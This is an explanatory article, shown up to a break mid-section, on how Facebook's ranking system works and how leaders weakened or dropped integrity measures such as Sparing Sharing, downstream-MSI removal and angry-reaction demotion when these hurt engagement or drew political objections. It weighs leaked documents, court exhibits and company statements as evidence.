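# When platform safety lost to growth metrics, and what the cases mean for AI labs

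## How does a platform decide whether a safety change goes live?

Social media companies employ integrity teams to measure and reduce the harm their products do. These teams deal with misinformation, harassment, hate speech and organized manipulation, usually by changing the product. Between 2017 and 2026, leaked files, lawsuits and former employees brought out many cases in which companies weakened, delayed or switched off measures their own integrity teams had built. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, accounts for more of these cases than any other company. Often the measure had reduced how much people used the product. The companies dispute many of the alleged facts and motives. A similar argument can arise at AI labs between staff who test a model for danger and staff who want to release it.

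Most of the disputed measures changed a feed, the scrolling list of posts that a user sees when they open the app. This section therefore begins with the arithmetic that orders those posts.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Ranking is the automated scoring that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes Facebook's version using an imaginary user called Juan. The software first gathers the more than a thousand posts that Juan could see, which are those his friends, groups and pages have shared since his last login, plus some he missed earlier. It then determines which integrity measures apply to each post. A fast, lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500, and heavier models estimate how likely Juan is to like, comment on or share each remaining post. The software combines those estimates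 into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it mixes the types of content so that Juan does not get one video after another.

The core of the score is a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Each P is a model's prediction for this user and this post. Each w is a weight that people at the company choose. Changing a weight can change which post ranks first, as an invented example shows. Suppose Juan has a 20% chance of liking a friend's running video and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For an article about the Milky Way, the chances are 10% and 4%. If a like and a comment both count for 1, the video scores 0.21 and the article 0.14, so the video ranks first. If a comment counts for 5 instead, the same predictions give scores of 0.25 and 0.30, and the article ranks first.

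Ranking formulas have much the same basic structure across platforms, but real ones are more complicated. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full formula often has hundreds of extra terms. The version that X published in 2026 also gives weights to unwelcome reactions, such as the chance that a user will block or report the poster, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

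*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a practical reason why platforms predict clicks and comments rather than something closer to what the company or the user wants. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who come back, but the software can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show someone at a given moment. It can use that person's reactions to individual posts. An engagement metric is a count of how much people use a product, such as comments, shares, time spent or daily users. Cunningham and colleagues use "engagement" more narrowly, for what a user does to a single post, and "retention" for the choice to use the platform at all. One common measure of retention is the number of sessions, or visits to the app.

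Short-run engagement and long-run retention can conflict. *Ranking by Engagement*, a summary of the field by Cunningham, a former platform data scientist, says that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while the leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a fair amount of the first for a little of the second. Testimony published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) similarly says that established platforms typically do not simply aim to maximize short-run engagement. Both are fair corrections to the popular view that platforms are built just to get clicks, but they do not make ranking any less valuable to the company. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell over the following three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues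 collected.

### Taking a post down, or changing how it travels

Meta's *Taking action* describes the company's enforcement as "remove, reduce and inform". Removal deletes a post that breaks the written rules. Reduction, which most people in the field call demotion, leaves a post up but ranks it lower so that fewer people see it. According to *Types of Content We Demote*, Meta demotes material it considers problematic or low in quality. In the arithmetic above, a demotion multiplies the post's score by a number below one.

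It is hard to predict how much a demotion will reduce a post's reach. Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report from October 2019 whose author worried that even a 90% demotion could fail, because other parts of the ranking system had in some cases amplified a post hundreds of times. A post whose score is multiplied by 300 and then cut by 90% still has 30 times its original score. A small cut can also have a large effect. In a simple simulation from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post barely changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold, because each person who misses the post also doesn't pass it on.

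Demotion of this kind needs a classifier, a model that recognizes the bad post, and classifiers miss a lot, particularly outside English. Integrity staff therefore also built measures that ignore a post's content and act only on how it spreads, such as demoting every post that has already traveled through two or more reshares. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked Facebook plan, describes such measures as easier to defend because nobody at the company has to pass judgment on individual posts. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Bloomberg that the company used this kind of demotion sparingly because it hits harmless speech along with misinformation. It also affects ordinary sharing, so it is more likely to change the company's usage figures than removing a few thousand posts would be.

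### From a finding to a test

The reshare demotion, for example, began when Facebook's internal data showed that posts reshared by people with no connection to the original poster were helping spread misinformation. An integrity team designed a change to ranking based on this finding, then had to show what the change would do. Platforms measure this with an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of the product and compares the results. Because users are assigned at random, any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

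In the Big Levers plan, staff proposed a month-long test in most of the countries that Facebook rated at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. The test would include 4% of users, with 3% split among three different measures and 1% in a control group with the normal feed. The team would compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content". Although the measures were designed for countries at high risk of violence, the team would also compare the groups on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, is the engagement metric that Facebook adopted in 2018, which gave points to likes, reactions, comments and reshares.

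Companies formalize this with guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. A guardrail can limit how much misinformation may rise when a team tries to increase comments, or how far sessions may fall when a team tries to reduce misinformation. The Big Levers announcement gives no figure for the fall in sessions that would have blocked a safety change. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking and Design Transparency* (2021), written by a group of current and former platform staff, recommends that companies put integrity metrics first and check every ranking change against them.

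The length of a test can decide its result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks, although many companies also keep a "holdout", a group of users who go without new features for six to twelve months so that teams can measure their cumulative effect. When YouTube lowered the rank of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook ran something like the reverse experiment by stripping many of the quality terms out of a random group's feed: after a month those users were more active than everyone else, and after two years they were less active. A company that stopped either test early would have drawn the wrong commercial lesson, quite apart from the ethical one. (Rare harms are in any case harder to detect in a test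 than small losses of engagement.)

### Who decides, and what they are paid for

The results then go to a launch review, the meeting or procedure in which a company decides whether a change reaches users. The fullest description of Facebook's review is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a leaked December 2020 memo by a departing employee. Significant launches in News Feed, news and recommendations all went through a "cross-functional" review, which included departments besides the team that built the change. One of these was Public Policy, the department that deals with governments. The employee wrote that Public Policy often blocked changes that might harm powerful political actors, and cited a set of changes to group recommendations in July 2020 as an example. In response, Osborne told Bloomberg that the team that writes the platform's content rules also consults operations, engineering,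 human rights, civil rights, safety and communications staff.

Blocking authority is the power to stop or delay a release, not just advise against it. If the memo is right, Public Policy had this power in practice. The memo describes no matching power for integrity staff. According to Bloomberg's reading of the leaked files, they faced high barriers to launching anything and had to explain any effect on growth. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, ranked above both groups and controls a majority of the voting shares. Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked the documents, told a Senate committee that letting metrics drive decisions was itself Zuckerberg's decision, as Ortutay and Klepper reported.

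What counts as a good result depends on the goals that a team brings into the room. In another post in the leaked file, the departing Facebook employee supposed that a team's goal had this form:

goal = engagement − β × prevalence

Prevalence is roughly the share of what users see that breaks the rules, and β is how much engagement the company will give up to lower prevalence by one unit. Two managers can agree on the results of an A/B test and still disagree about the launch because they assume different values of β. The employee also thought that Facebook judged experiments on total engagement, with no discount for engagement that came from harmful posts. If so, other teams can be rewarded for undoing a demotion. Suppose the demotion suppresses a kind of clickbait that used to bring in many comments. If an engineer then makes an unrelated change that happens to bring the clickbait back,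 comments will rise in the test and the change will look ready to launch.

Outsiders cannot tell how strongly Facebook tied pay to engagement, because it published no weights for its bonus formula. Until early 2019 the formula had six factors, including user growth, increased sharing and product quality, according to *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019). Zuckerberg then added progress on "major social issues", but the company gave none of the new factors a fixed weight, and its chief technology officer admitted that there was no easy formula for measuring such progress. Haugen later said that bonuses depended on meaningful social interactions (MSI), so a change that lowered this metric would also lower colleagues' pay. Facebook's representatives declined to say whether staff incentives depended on the algorithm's performance, according to The Nation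 Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*. Product teams also face a simpler pressure, because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch, according to The Public's Radio's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

A platform may launch a safety change even if it reduces engagement. Project Daisy hid the public count of likes on a post. According to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, tests on both Facebook and Instagram showed that the change lowered revenue, advertising and engagement measures but benefited teenagers' well-being. The company dropped it on Facebook, where teenagers were a much smaller part of the audience, and went ahead on Instagram, partly because policy makers, journalists and academics had liked the idea. The launch was delayed until May 2021. Outside approval seems to have mattered a good deal in this decision,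 so a case that looks like a contest between safety and growth may involve other pressures too.

### What the evidence can bear

Much of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents that Haugen took with her, including research reports, proposals, presentations and staff conversations, by Gizmodo's description. They are strong evidence of what staff measured and proposed, but much weaker evidence of who rejected a proposal and why. In *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, from the newsletter Platformer, a former integrity worker says that many of the papers are off-the-cuff posts by people with no part in the decision, and that readers can't tell which authors knew what they were talking about because names and job titles are redacted. The departing employee's file is an example. Its author had not closely followed the debate over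 one type of demotion and apologized for possibly mischaracterizing it, though a colleague who had worked on it replied that much of the criticism was right. Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, quotes Facebook's objection that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could support no fair conclusion about the company. That objection is too strong, because a selection can mislead about how often something happened without making the test results in it invalid.

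Court exhibits can reveal more about a company than leaks do, because a judge can order it to hand over files that no employee would have thought to leak. Lawyers then choose which pages the jury sees. In a 2026 trial in Los Angeles over whether Instagram addicts children, the family's lawyers showed internal "milestones" in which daily use per person rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the product valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. The exhibit proves that someone wrote the projection down, but not that any team's work depended on it. Plaintiffs' filings call for more caution than exhibits because they are arguments, and so do digests of filings by campaign groups such as the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which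 pick out the most damaging passages.

Witnesses under oath can be prosecuted for lying, but not for failing to remember. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, shown documents in Los Angeles about raising the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, said he did not remember the context. Admissions against a witness's own interest carry more weight. In a deposition for a New Mexico case, Zuckerberg accepted that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals until some point in 2017, according to Fortune (2026). Popular Science's *The Facebook whistleblower’s Congressional hearing was a ‘big tobacco moment’ for tech* records the company's response to Haugen, which stressed that she had never attended a decision meeting with its top executives. That limits what she can establish about those executives'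 motives, but it does little to undermine the documents themselves.

Anonymous interviews sometimes supply a firsthand account that the documents lack, but readers cannot check the speaker's position or grudges. Platformer's warning about unnamed authors, for example, came from an unnamed source. Company statements are most useful when they are specific. Facebook's head of policy told Ortutay's agency that the company had never prioritized engagement over safety, a claim that is hard to test. Osborne's more specific remark about reshares confirms that the demotion existed and that Facebook chose to use it rarely. Only the reason remains in dispute. Osborne cited the harm to benign speech, while Haugen said that the company would not give up the extra content that reshares put into people's feeds.

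## Why did Facebook refuse or weaken changes to its ranking?

Facebook's leaders rejected or weakened ranking changes for two main reasons. Some executives objected that a change would hurt one political side more than the other, or that the company should not judge what people said. In other cases, the change lowered a measure of how much people used Facebook. The recorded objections from 2017 and 2018 are mostly political. The clearest evidence that leaders decided a case based on engagement comes from 2020, two years after Facebook began ranking posts by meaningful social interactions (MSI).

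### Common Ground and Sparing Sharing

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began to study whether its products were driving people apart. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes this work, drawing on internal documents and interviews with people involved. Chris Cox, then the chief product officer, championed it. A task force called Common Ground and the newly created integrity teams carried it out. In 2016 a company researcher, Monica Lee, had already found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Her presentation attributed 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendation tools.

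The Common Ground team decided to work only on the vilification of opponents, and not to police opinions or stop arguments. Under one proposal, the moderators of a parenting group could have moved a fight about vaccines into a temporary subgroup, or limited how often members posted about it. Another would have suggested a wider range of groups to users. The team warned in mid-2018 that such features might lower engagement, called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". So the staff expected a commercial cost, but Horwitz and Seetharaman report that executives objected for other reasons.

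The integrity teams encountered polarization while trying to reduce fake news, spam and clickbait. They found that a small group of hyperpartisan users caused a disproportionate share of these problems, and that in the United States there were more hyperpartisan accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left. A rule with no political content could therefore affect one side more. For example, reducing the reach of headlines like "You Won't Believe What Happened Next" hurt conservative pages more than liberal ones in total. Staff also wanted to suppress clickbait about politics more heavily than other clickbait, but the company dropped that plan after internal vetting. After negative reviews from the policy team, it also dropped a plan to build a classifier for hyperpolarized content.

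A proposal called "Sparing Sharing" got further. It would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, began to push for limits on these users' influence soon after he took over the News Feed integrity team in January 2017. In a feed that runs on engagement, someone who reacts to 1,500 posts supplies a hundred times as many signals as someone who reacts to 15. The hyperactive accounts were also far more partisan than average, and some were on the platform for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Under Sparing Sharing, the far right and the far left would have lost the most reach, and moderate users would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and against manipulation of the sort Russia had attempted in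 2016.

Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other senior executives resisted the change. According to people who heard him, Kaplan said it would be unfair to an imaginary Girl Scout troop whose members shared prolifically to sell cookies. He later told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The objection has some force, as does Facebook's similar objection to demoting reshares. But as participants recalled it, the debate centered on a hypothetical troop rather than a count of the harmless pages that would have lost reach.

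The dispute went up to Mark Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength and, according to people briefed on the meeting, asked staff not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year. The weakened version may not have lasted either. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Gizmodo's directory of leaked files (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues), includes a document titled "Depreciating Sparing Sharing", though the title alone doesn't establish when or why Facebook retired the measure.

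### "Eat Your Veggies" and the political objections

Staff called the process that vetted these proposals "Eat Your Veggies". It was a cross-functional review like the one in the departing employee's memo. Engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments all had to approve every significant integrity change to ranking, and communications staff or Kaplan's team could end a project. Lindsey Shepard, a former product marketing director who helped set up the process, said it arose from a reasonable worry that overzealous engineers might let their own politics influence the platform. When the departments could not agree, they wrote up the different views and took them to Zuckerberg.

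Kaplan had been deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. He became more involved in ranking decisions after 2016, when conservatives accused Facebook of suppressing stories from right-leaning outlets in its list of trending news. The accusation damaged the company's standing with Republicans, although an internal review did not substantiate it. People familiar with Kaplan's comments said that he called the efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic", and that he was hard to persuade because of the proposals' uneven effect on conservative users and publishers. Kaplan described his role as bringing "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the vetting, and said that he and other executives had approved some of the changes.

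Facebook replied the day after the article appeared. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity, complained that the journalists had used "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that the company did not care. He pointed to many measures Facebook had taken, including demoting posts that fact-checkers rated false, no longer recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules, and putting more than 35,000 people to work on safety and security. He wrote that some of the steps had cost revenue. He defended Eat Your Veggies as an answer to critics who thought that technology companies did too little to foresee unintended uses of their products.

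Rosen's list is good evidence that Facebook did act, and Horwitz and Seetharaman also report partial successes, such as penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. But the list does not explain why Facebook cut the strength of Sparing Sharing by four-fifths. Rosen also described the vetting as a check on the safety of new products, whereas Shepard described it as a check on the people proposing safety changes.

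Later documents fit the political explanation better than Rosen's. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published an internal post from August 2019 about a plan to favor news sources that users had rated trustworthy. According to the post, Facebook decided not to reduce low-quality news, to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias. A year later, public relations and policy staff appear to have stopped a fix that would have kept highly partisan pages out of people's feeds, again because they expected accusations of bias. A spokesperson had earlier denied that the company withheld any News Feed change because of its effect on one political party, and declined to comment on the discrepancy.

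*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes two more cases. A proposal called "correct the record" would have notified people who had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions said that policy executives vetoed it because the notices would go mostly to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool demoted "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke a flood of hateful comments. Facebook used it in groups but not on pages, where similar sources said it would have mainly affected right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed both stories. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than hoped, and that a page should not lose reach because of its followers' comments, especially since opponents could post toxic comments on purpose to hurt it. The risk of such sabotage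 is a serious design problem regardless of the politics.

These objections would have applied even to a change that had no effect on how much people used Facebook. They were also based on American politics, although most Facebook users were outside the United States. Uribe said that proposals like his did affect conservatives more in the United States, but that the opposite was true in other countries.

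In September 2018, managers reorganized the News Feed team and told employees that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Common Ground disbanded. Cox left several months later over a separate disagreement about encrypted messaging, and the remaining staff lost their only senior advocate.

### Meaningful social interactions

The first item on Rosen's list was the introduction of MSI, a January 2018 ranking change that favored posts from friends and family over news. When he cited it as a remedy for polarization, Facebook's data scientists had been warning for more than a year that it rewarded outrage.

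Facebook adopted MSI partly because people were interacting less. Comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked files. People had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. Staff suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause, but one data scientist admitted in 2020 that they had never worked it out.

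Zuckerberg gave the public a different reason. He cited research finding that passively watching things on Facebook was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he said he expected time spent to fall. Both motives were probably real. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

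Staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each interaction should earn, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN article drawing on the internal notes. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also analyzed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. The points therefore reflected both what users valued and what kept them posting. Many users said they put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare without added text earned as many points as five likes.

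At launch, a like earned 1 point. A reaction, such as the angry or the laughing face, earned 5, as did a plain reshare. A "significant" comment, which meant roughly one of five words or more, earned 30. Take two invented posts, one that people quietly enjoy and one that starts an argument:

| Interaction | Points each | Pleasant post | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 1,000 likes = 1,000 | 200 likes = 200 |
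| Angry reactions | 5 | none | 100 reactions = 500 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 10 comments = 300 | 60 comments = 1,800 |
| **MSI** | | **1,300** | **2,500** |

The argument scored almost twice as high as the pleasant post, though it drew only 360 interactions compared with 1,010. A grateful comment and an insult earned the same points. Facebook adjusted the total for how well people knew each other, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If everyone who joined the argument was a stranger to the poster, its 2,500 points would shrink to 750. The formula therefore favored friends, but an argument among friends still scored higher than their approval without comments.

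MSI counts interactions that have already happened. To order a feed, the software put predictions of the same kinds of interaction into the weighted sum described earlier. The scores had no upper limit. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a data scientist found in 2019 that some posts scored as high as a billion, while the average post scored a few hundred. This helps explain why staff worried that even a large demotion could fail. Facebook also set very high weights on features that it wanted people to adopt. A live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, and according to one document, this caused several poor-quality videos to spread very rapidly.

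MSI helped Facebook commercially for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that time spent looking at News Feed rose during 2018, along with revenue. The first measure may cover the whole platform and the second only the feed. The benefits were also uneven. In India, MSI reduced daily use on Android phones, and by the end of September 2018 Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased sessions.

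### The warnings about outrage

In repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking favored his most divisive material. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while articles about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti also had a business reason to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

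In November 2018 a Facebook researcher checked for the pattern internally and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers. The correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative article can produce both, but that distinction hardly matters to a publisher choosing what to write next. The researcher predicted that some publishers would pursue the profit even if it harmed their audience.

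Political parties described the same incentive to two Facebook researchers, who reported in April 2019 that several parties across Europe said the 2018 change had made politics worse. The social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

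The politicians who made these statements had an obvious reason to blame someone else for their own attacks, and an outside analysis only partly supports what they said. Dominik Batorski of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender examined public posts for a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Negative posts did seem to get more shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two biggest parties, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of its rival Law and Justice became more positive after the change. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere.

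Republicans suspected that Facebook had designed the 2018 change to hurt them. Party leaders and Donald Trump's digital strategist, Brad Parscale, complained to Facebook executives that June. Outside data suggest that the change helped them. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages, which found that engagement with Republican pages had risen significantly on Facebook by the fall of 2018 but not on Twitter. The researchers could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

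In public, Facebook defended the change as a way to encourage conversations between family and friends. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", its spokesperson told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), citing research that found some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the data scientists had claimed only that MSI had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that reshares contained far too much misinformation and violent content.

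### Downstream MSI and the "material tradeoff"

The repair work came to focus on reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", much like the reshare demotion described earlier. He wrote that publishers and political operatives said the ranking's preference for reshares had led them to be more sensational.

Staff then identified a term in the ranking formula that they called downstream MSI. The ordinary terms estimated what a user such as Juan would do with a post. Downstream MSI estimated how much other people would comment on and share the post as it was reshared from person to person. A post could therefore rise in Juan's feed because strangers were likely to argue about it later. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two subjects in the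 spring of 2020.

That left out everything the software did not recognize as civic or health content. The gap was widest in some of the places where Facebook expected the most harm. The leaked Big Levers plan proposed removing the downstream term from all posts in the test because Facebook staff knew that the civic classifier missed a lot in many countries at high risk of violence. Facebook was already making changes in a few such countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

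Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, took a proposal for a wider removal to Zuckerberg in April 2020. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues afterwards. She said he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her message is unusually good evidence of Facebook's reason, because she had presented the proposal herself, was telling colleagues what they could build, and had no obvious motive to make Zuckerberg look bad. But she recorded a condition for launching, not the result of a test, and gave no figure for what counted as material.

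The condition was still hard to meet. Downstream MSI was in the formula to increase comments and shares, which MSI counts, so removing the term from every post was likely to lower the metric. The ranking team had also concluded more than a year earlier that pursuing MSI no longer brought people back to the app more often, so a fall in MSI no longer meant a fall in use. Zuckerberg may have had other reasons to protect the metric, since a lively comment section might be valuable in itself.

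### What changed in 2021

In February 2021, a month after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Facebook began testing ways to show people less political content. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) reported that August in *Political Content in Feeds*, the company's running log of the project, that some engagement signals were better guides than others to what people found valuable. Facebook would gradually give less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more to the chance that they would react badly to it. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022. Zuckerberg had turned down Stepanov's broader proposal in April 2020.

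Lars Backstrom, the engineering executive in charge of News Feed ranking, said that the disadvantages of engagement metrics now outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. User surveys and criticism after the riot had both contributed to that conclusion. Facebook also probably had less to lose than in 2020, because it estimated that political posts made up only about 3% of what Americans saw. It could give up comments and shares on those posts and keep its engagement-based ranking for nearly everything else.

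Zuckerberg and the board then went much further. In late 2021, tired of accusations of bias, they chose the most drastic of several options and ordered staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible, according to The Wall Street Journal. Views fell more for established news outlets than for publishers that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the result, so Meta retreated. A spokeswoman told The Washington Times in 2023 that people had wanted to see less politics but still be able to engage with it, and that Meta had tested ways to do this. By then, politics made up less than 3% of views, down from 6% around the 2020 election, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today.

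The episode suggests that less engagement does not necessarily mean a healthier feed. Demoting a whole subject is much cruder than removing the reward for arguments about it. Meta reversed course in January 2025, announcing that it would again rank political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, using signals such as likes and views (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*).

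### "Bad for the world"

In November 2020, around the time Facebook briefly gave more weight to the quality of news publishers after the US election, another team reported on experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, then demoted those posts in an A/B test.

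The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the staff wrote in a summary that Roose and colleagues reviewed. Facebook approved the staff's second attempt, a model that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable material in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent held steady.

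The team weakened its own design after seeing the sessions figure, so no executive had to refuse it. Presumably the team expected the stronger version to fail at the launch review. The summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason, in the team's own words, which makes this better evidence that an engagement metric decided the outcome than anything from the disputes of 2017 and 2018. Roose and colleagues do not report how far sessions fell, and we would judge the company's priorities very differently if the loss was 0.05% rather than 5%.

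Osborne, Facebook's spokesman, replied that the company never made a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people talking to reporters had no power to decide. The first claim allows that time spent was one reason among several, and it does not address other metrics. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the industry, testified to the Senate in April 2021 that Facebook judged its teams on sessions and growth in weekly users, not on time spent. A senator repeated the claim in written questions to Meta (2021).

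Another experiment suggests that staff could drop an idea even earlier. A researcher turned off video autoplay in News Feed and judged that this might be good for users' well-being in the abstract. But the researcher thought doing it worldwide would be difficult because MSI and long sessions fell immediately, according to Cameron and colleagues' summary of the document.

### The angry face

Facebook had added five reactions to the like button in 2016, and from 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes. A reaction took slightly more effort than a like, which staff read as a sign that the post had made more of an impression. One employee asked in advance whether this would favor controversial posts, and a colleague answered that it was possible. Merrill and Oremus traced what happened next through the leaked files:

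| When | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

The cuts of 2018 and early 2020 applied to every reaction equally. By 2019 the data scientists knew this was too blunt, because angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. In July of that year staff began circulating a plan to count the angry, "wow" and "haha" reactions as one like or as nothing. This would have been easier than teaching software to recognize a toxic comment. At the last minute the company decided against the worldwide version. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not trying to distinguish one emotion from another.

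Some employees thought that a company should not rank human emotions, an objection that was neither partisan nor commercial. One pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But Facebook was already ranking emotions when it gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. Appearances also mattered. In July 2020, the staff drafting the new weights asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

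When Facebook finally cut the angry face's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights in the same overhaul, so it is harder to attribute these results to the angry face's weight alone. The steady activity is not very surprising, because people clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry clicks added only about 3% to the points from likes.

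The benefit was limited for a similar reason. If angry reactions had a weight of zero and the other launch weights stayed the same, the argument in the earlier example would score 2,000 instead of 2,500. That would still be higher than the pleasant post's 1,300, because most of the argument's points came from comments.

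## Why were the 2020 emergency measures switched off?

In the fall of 2020, Facebook turned on emergency settings that it called break-glass measures, including some ranking changes that Mark Zuckerberg would not accept as permanent. It withdrew more than half of the measures after the presidential election, mostly in December, and turned many back on after rioters entered the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The company had always meant the measures to be temporary, and by early December the violent incitement it tracked had fallen to its pre-election level. Facebook had kept some of the measures for emergencies partly because they reduced growth, but no published document shows that growth was the deciding reason for the December withdrawal.

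Most of the dates come from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a leaked draft by investigators for the House January 6 Committee. The investigators were the committee's "Purple team" (Hendrix, 2023, *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*), and they had company emails and a full list of the measures. The committee never published the draft. Unnamed sources in The Washington Post's *What the Jan. 6 probe found out about social media* (2023) said the committee's leaders did not want to look far beyond Donald Trump or fight powerful technology companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren denied resisting the social media material and said she had edited the report to cite the committee's evidence instead of news articles. The draft is more reliable for its dates and quoted emails than for its interpretations of them.

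### What the measures changed

Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 measures for the election. In the January 6 Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen compared them to the brake on a car, where a light touch slows the system a little and a harder one may stop it.

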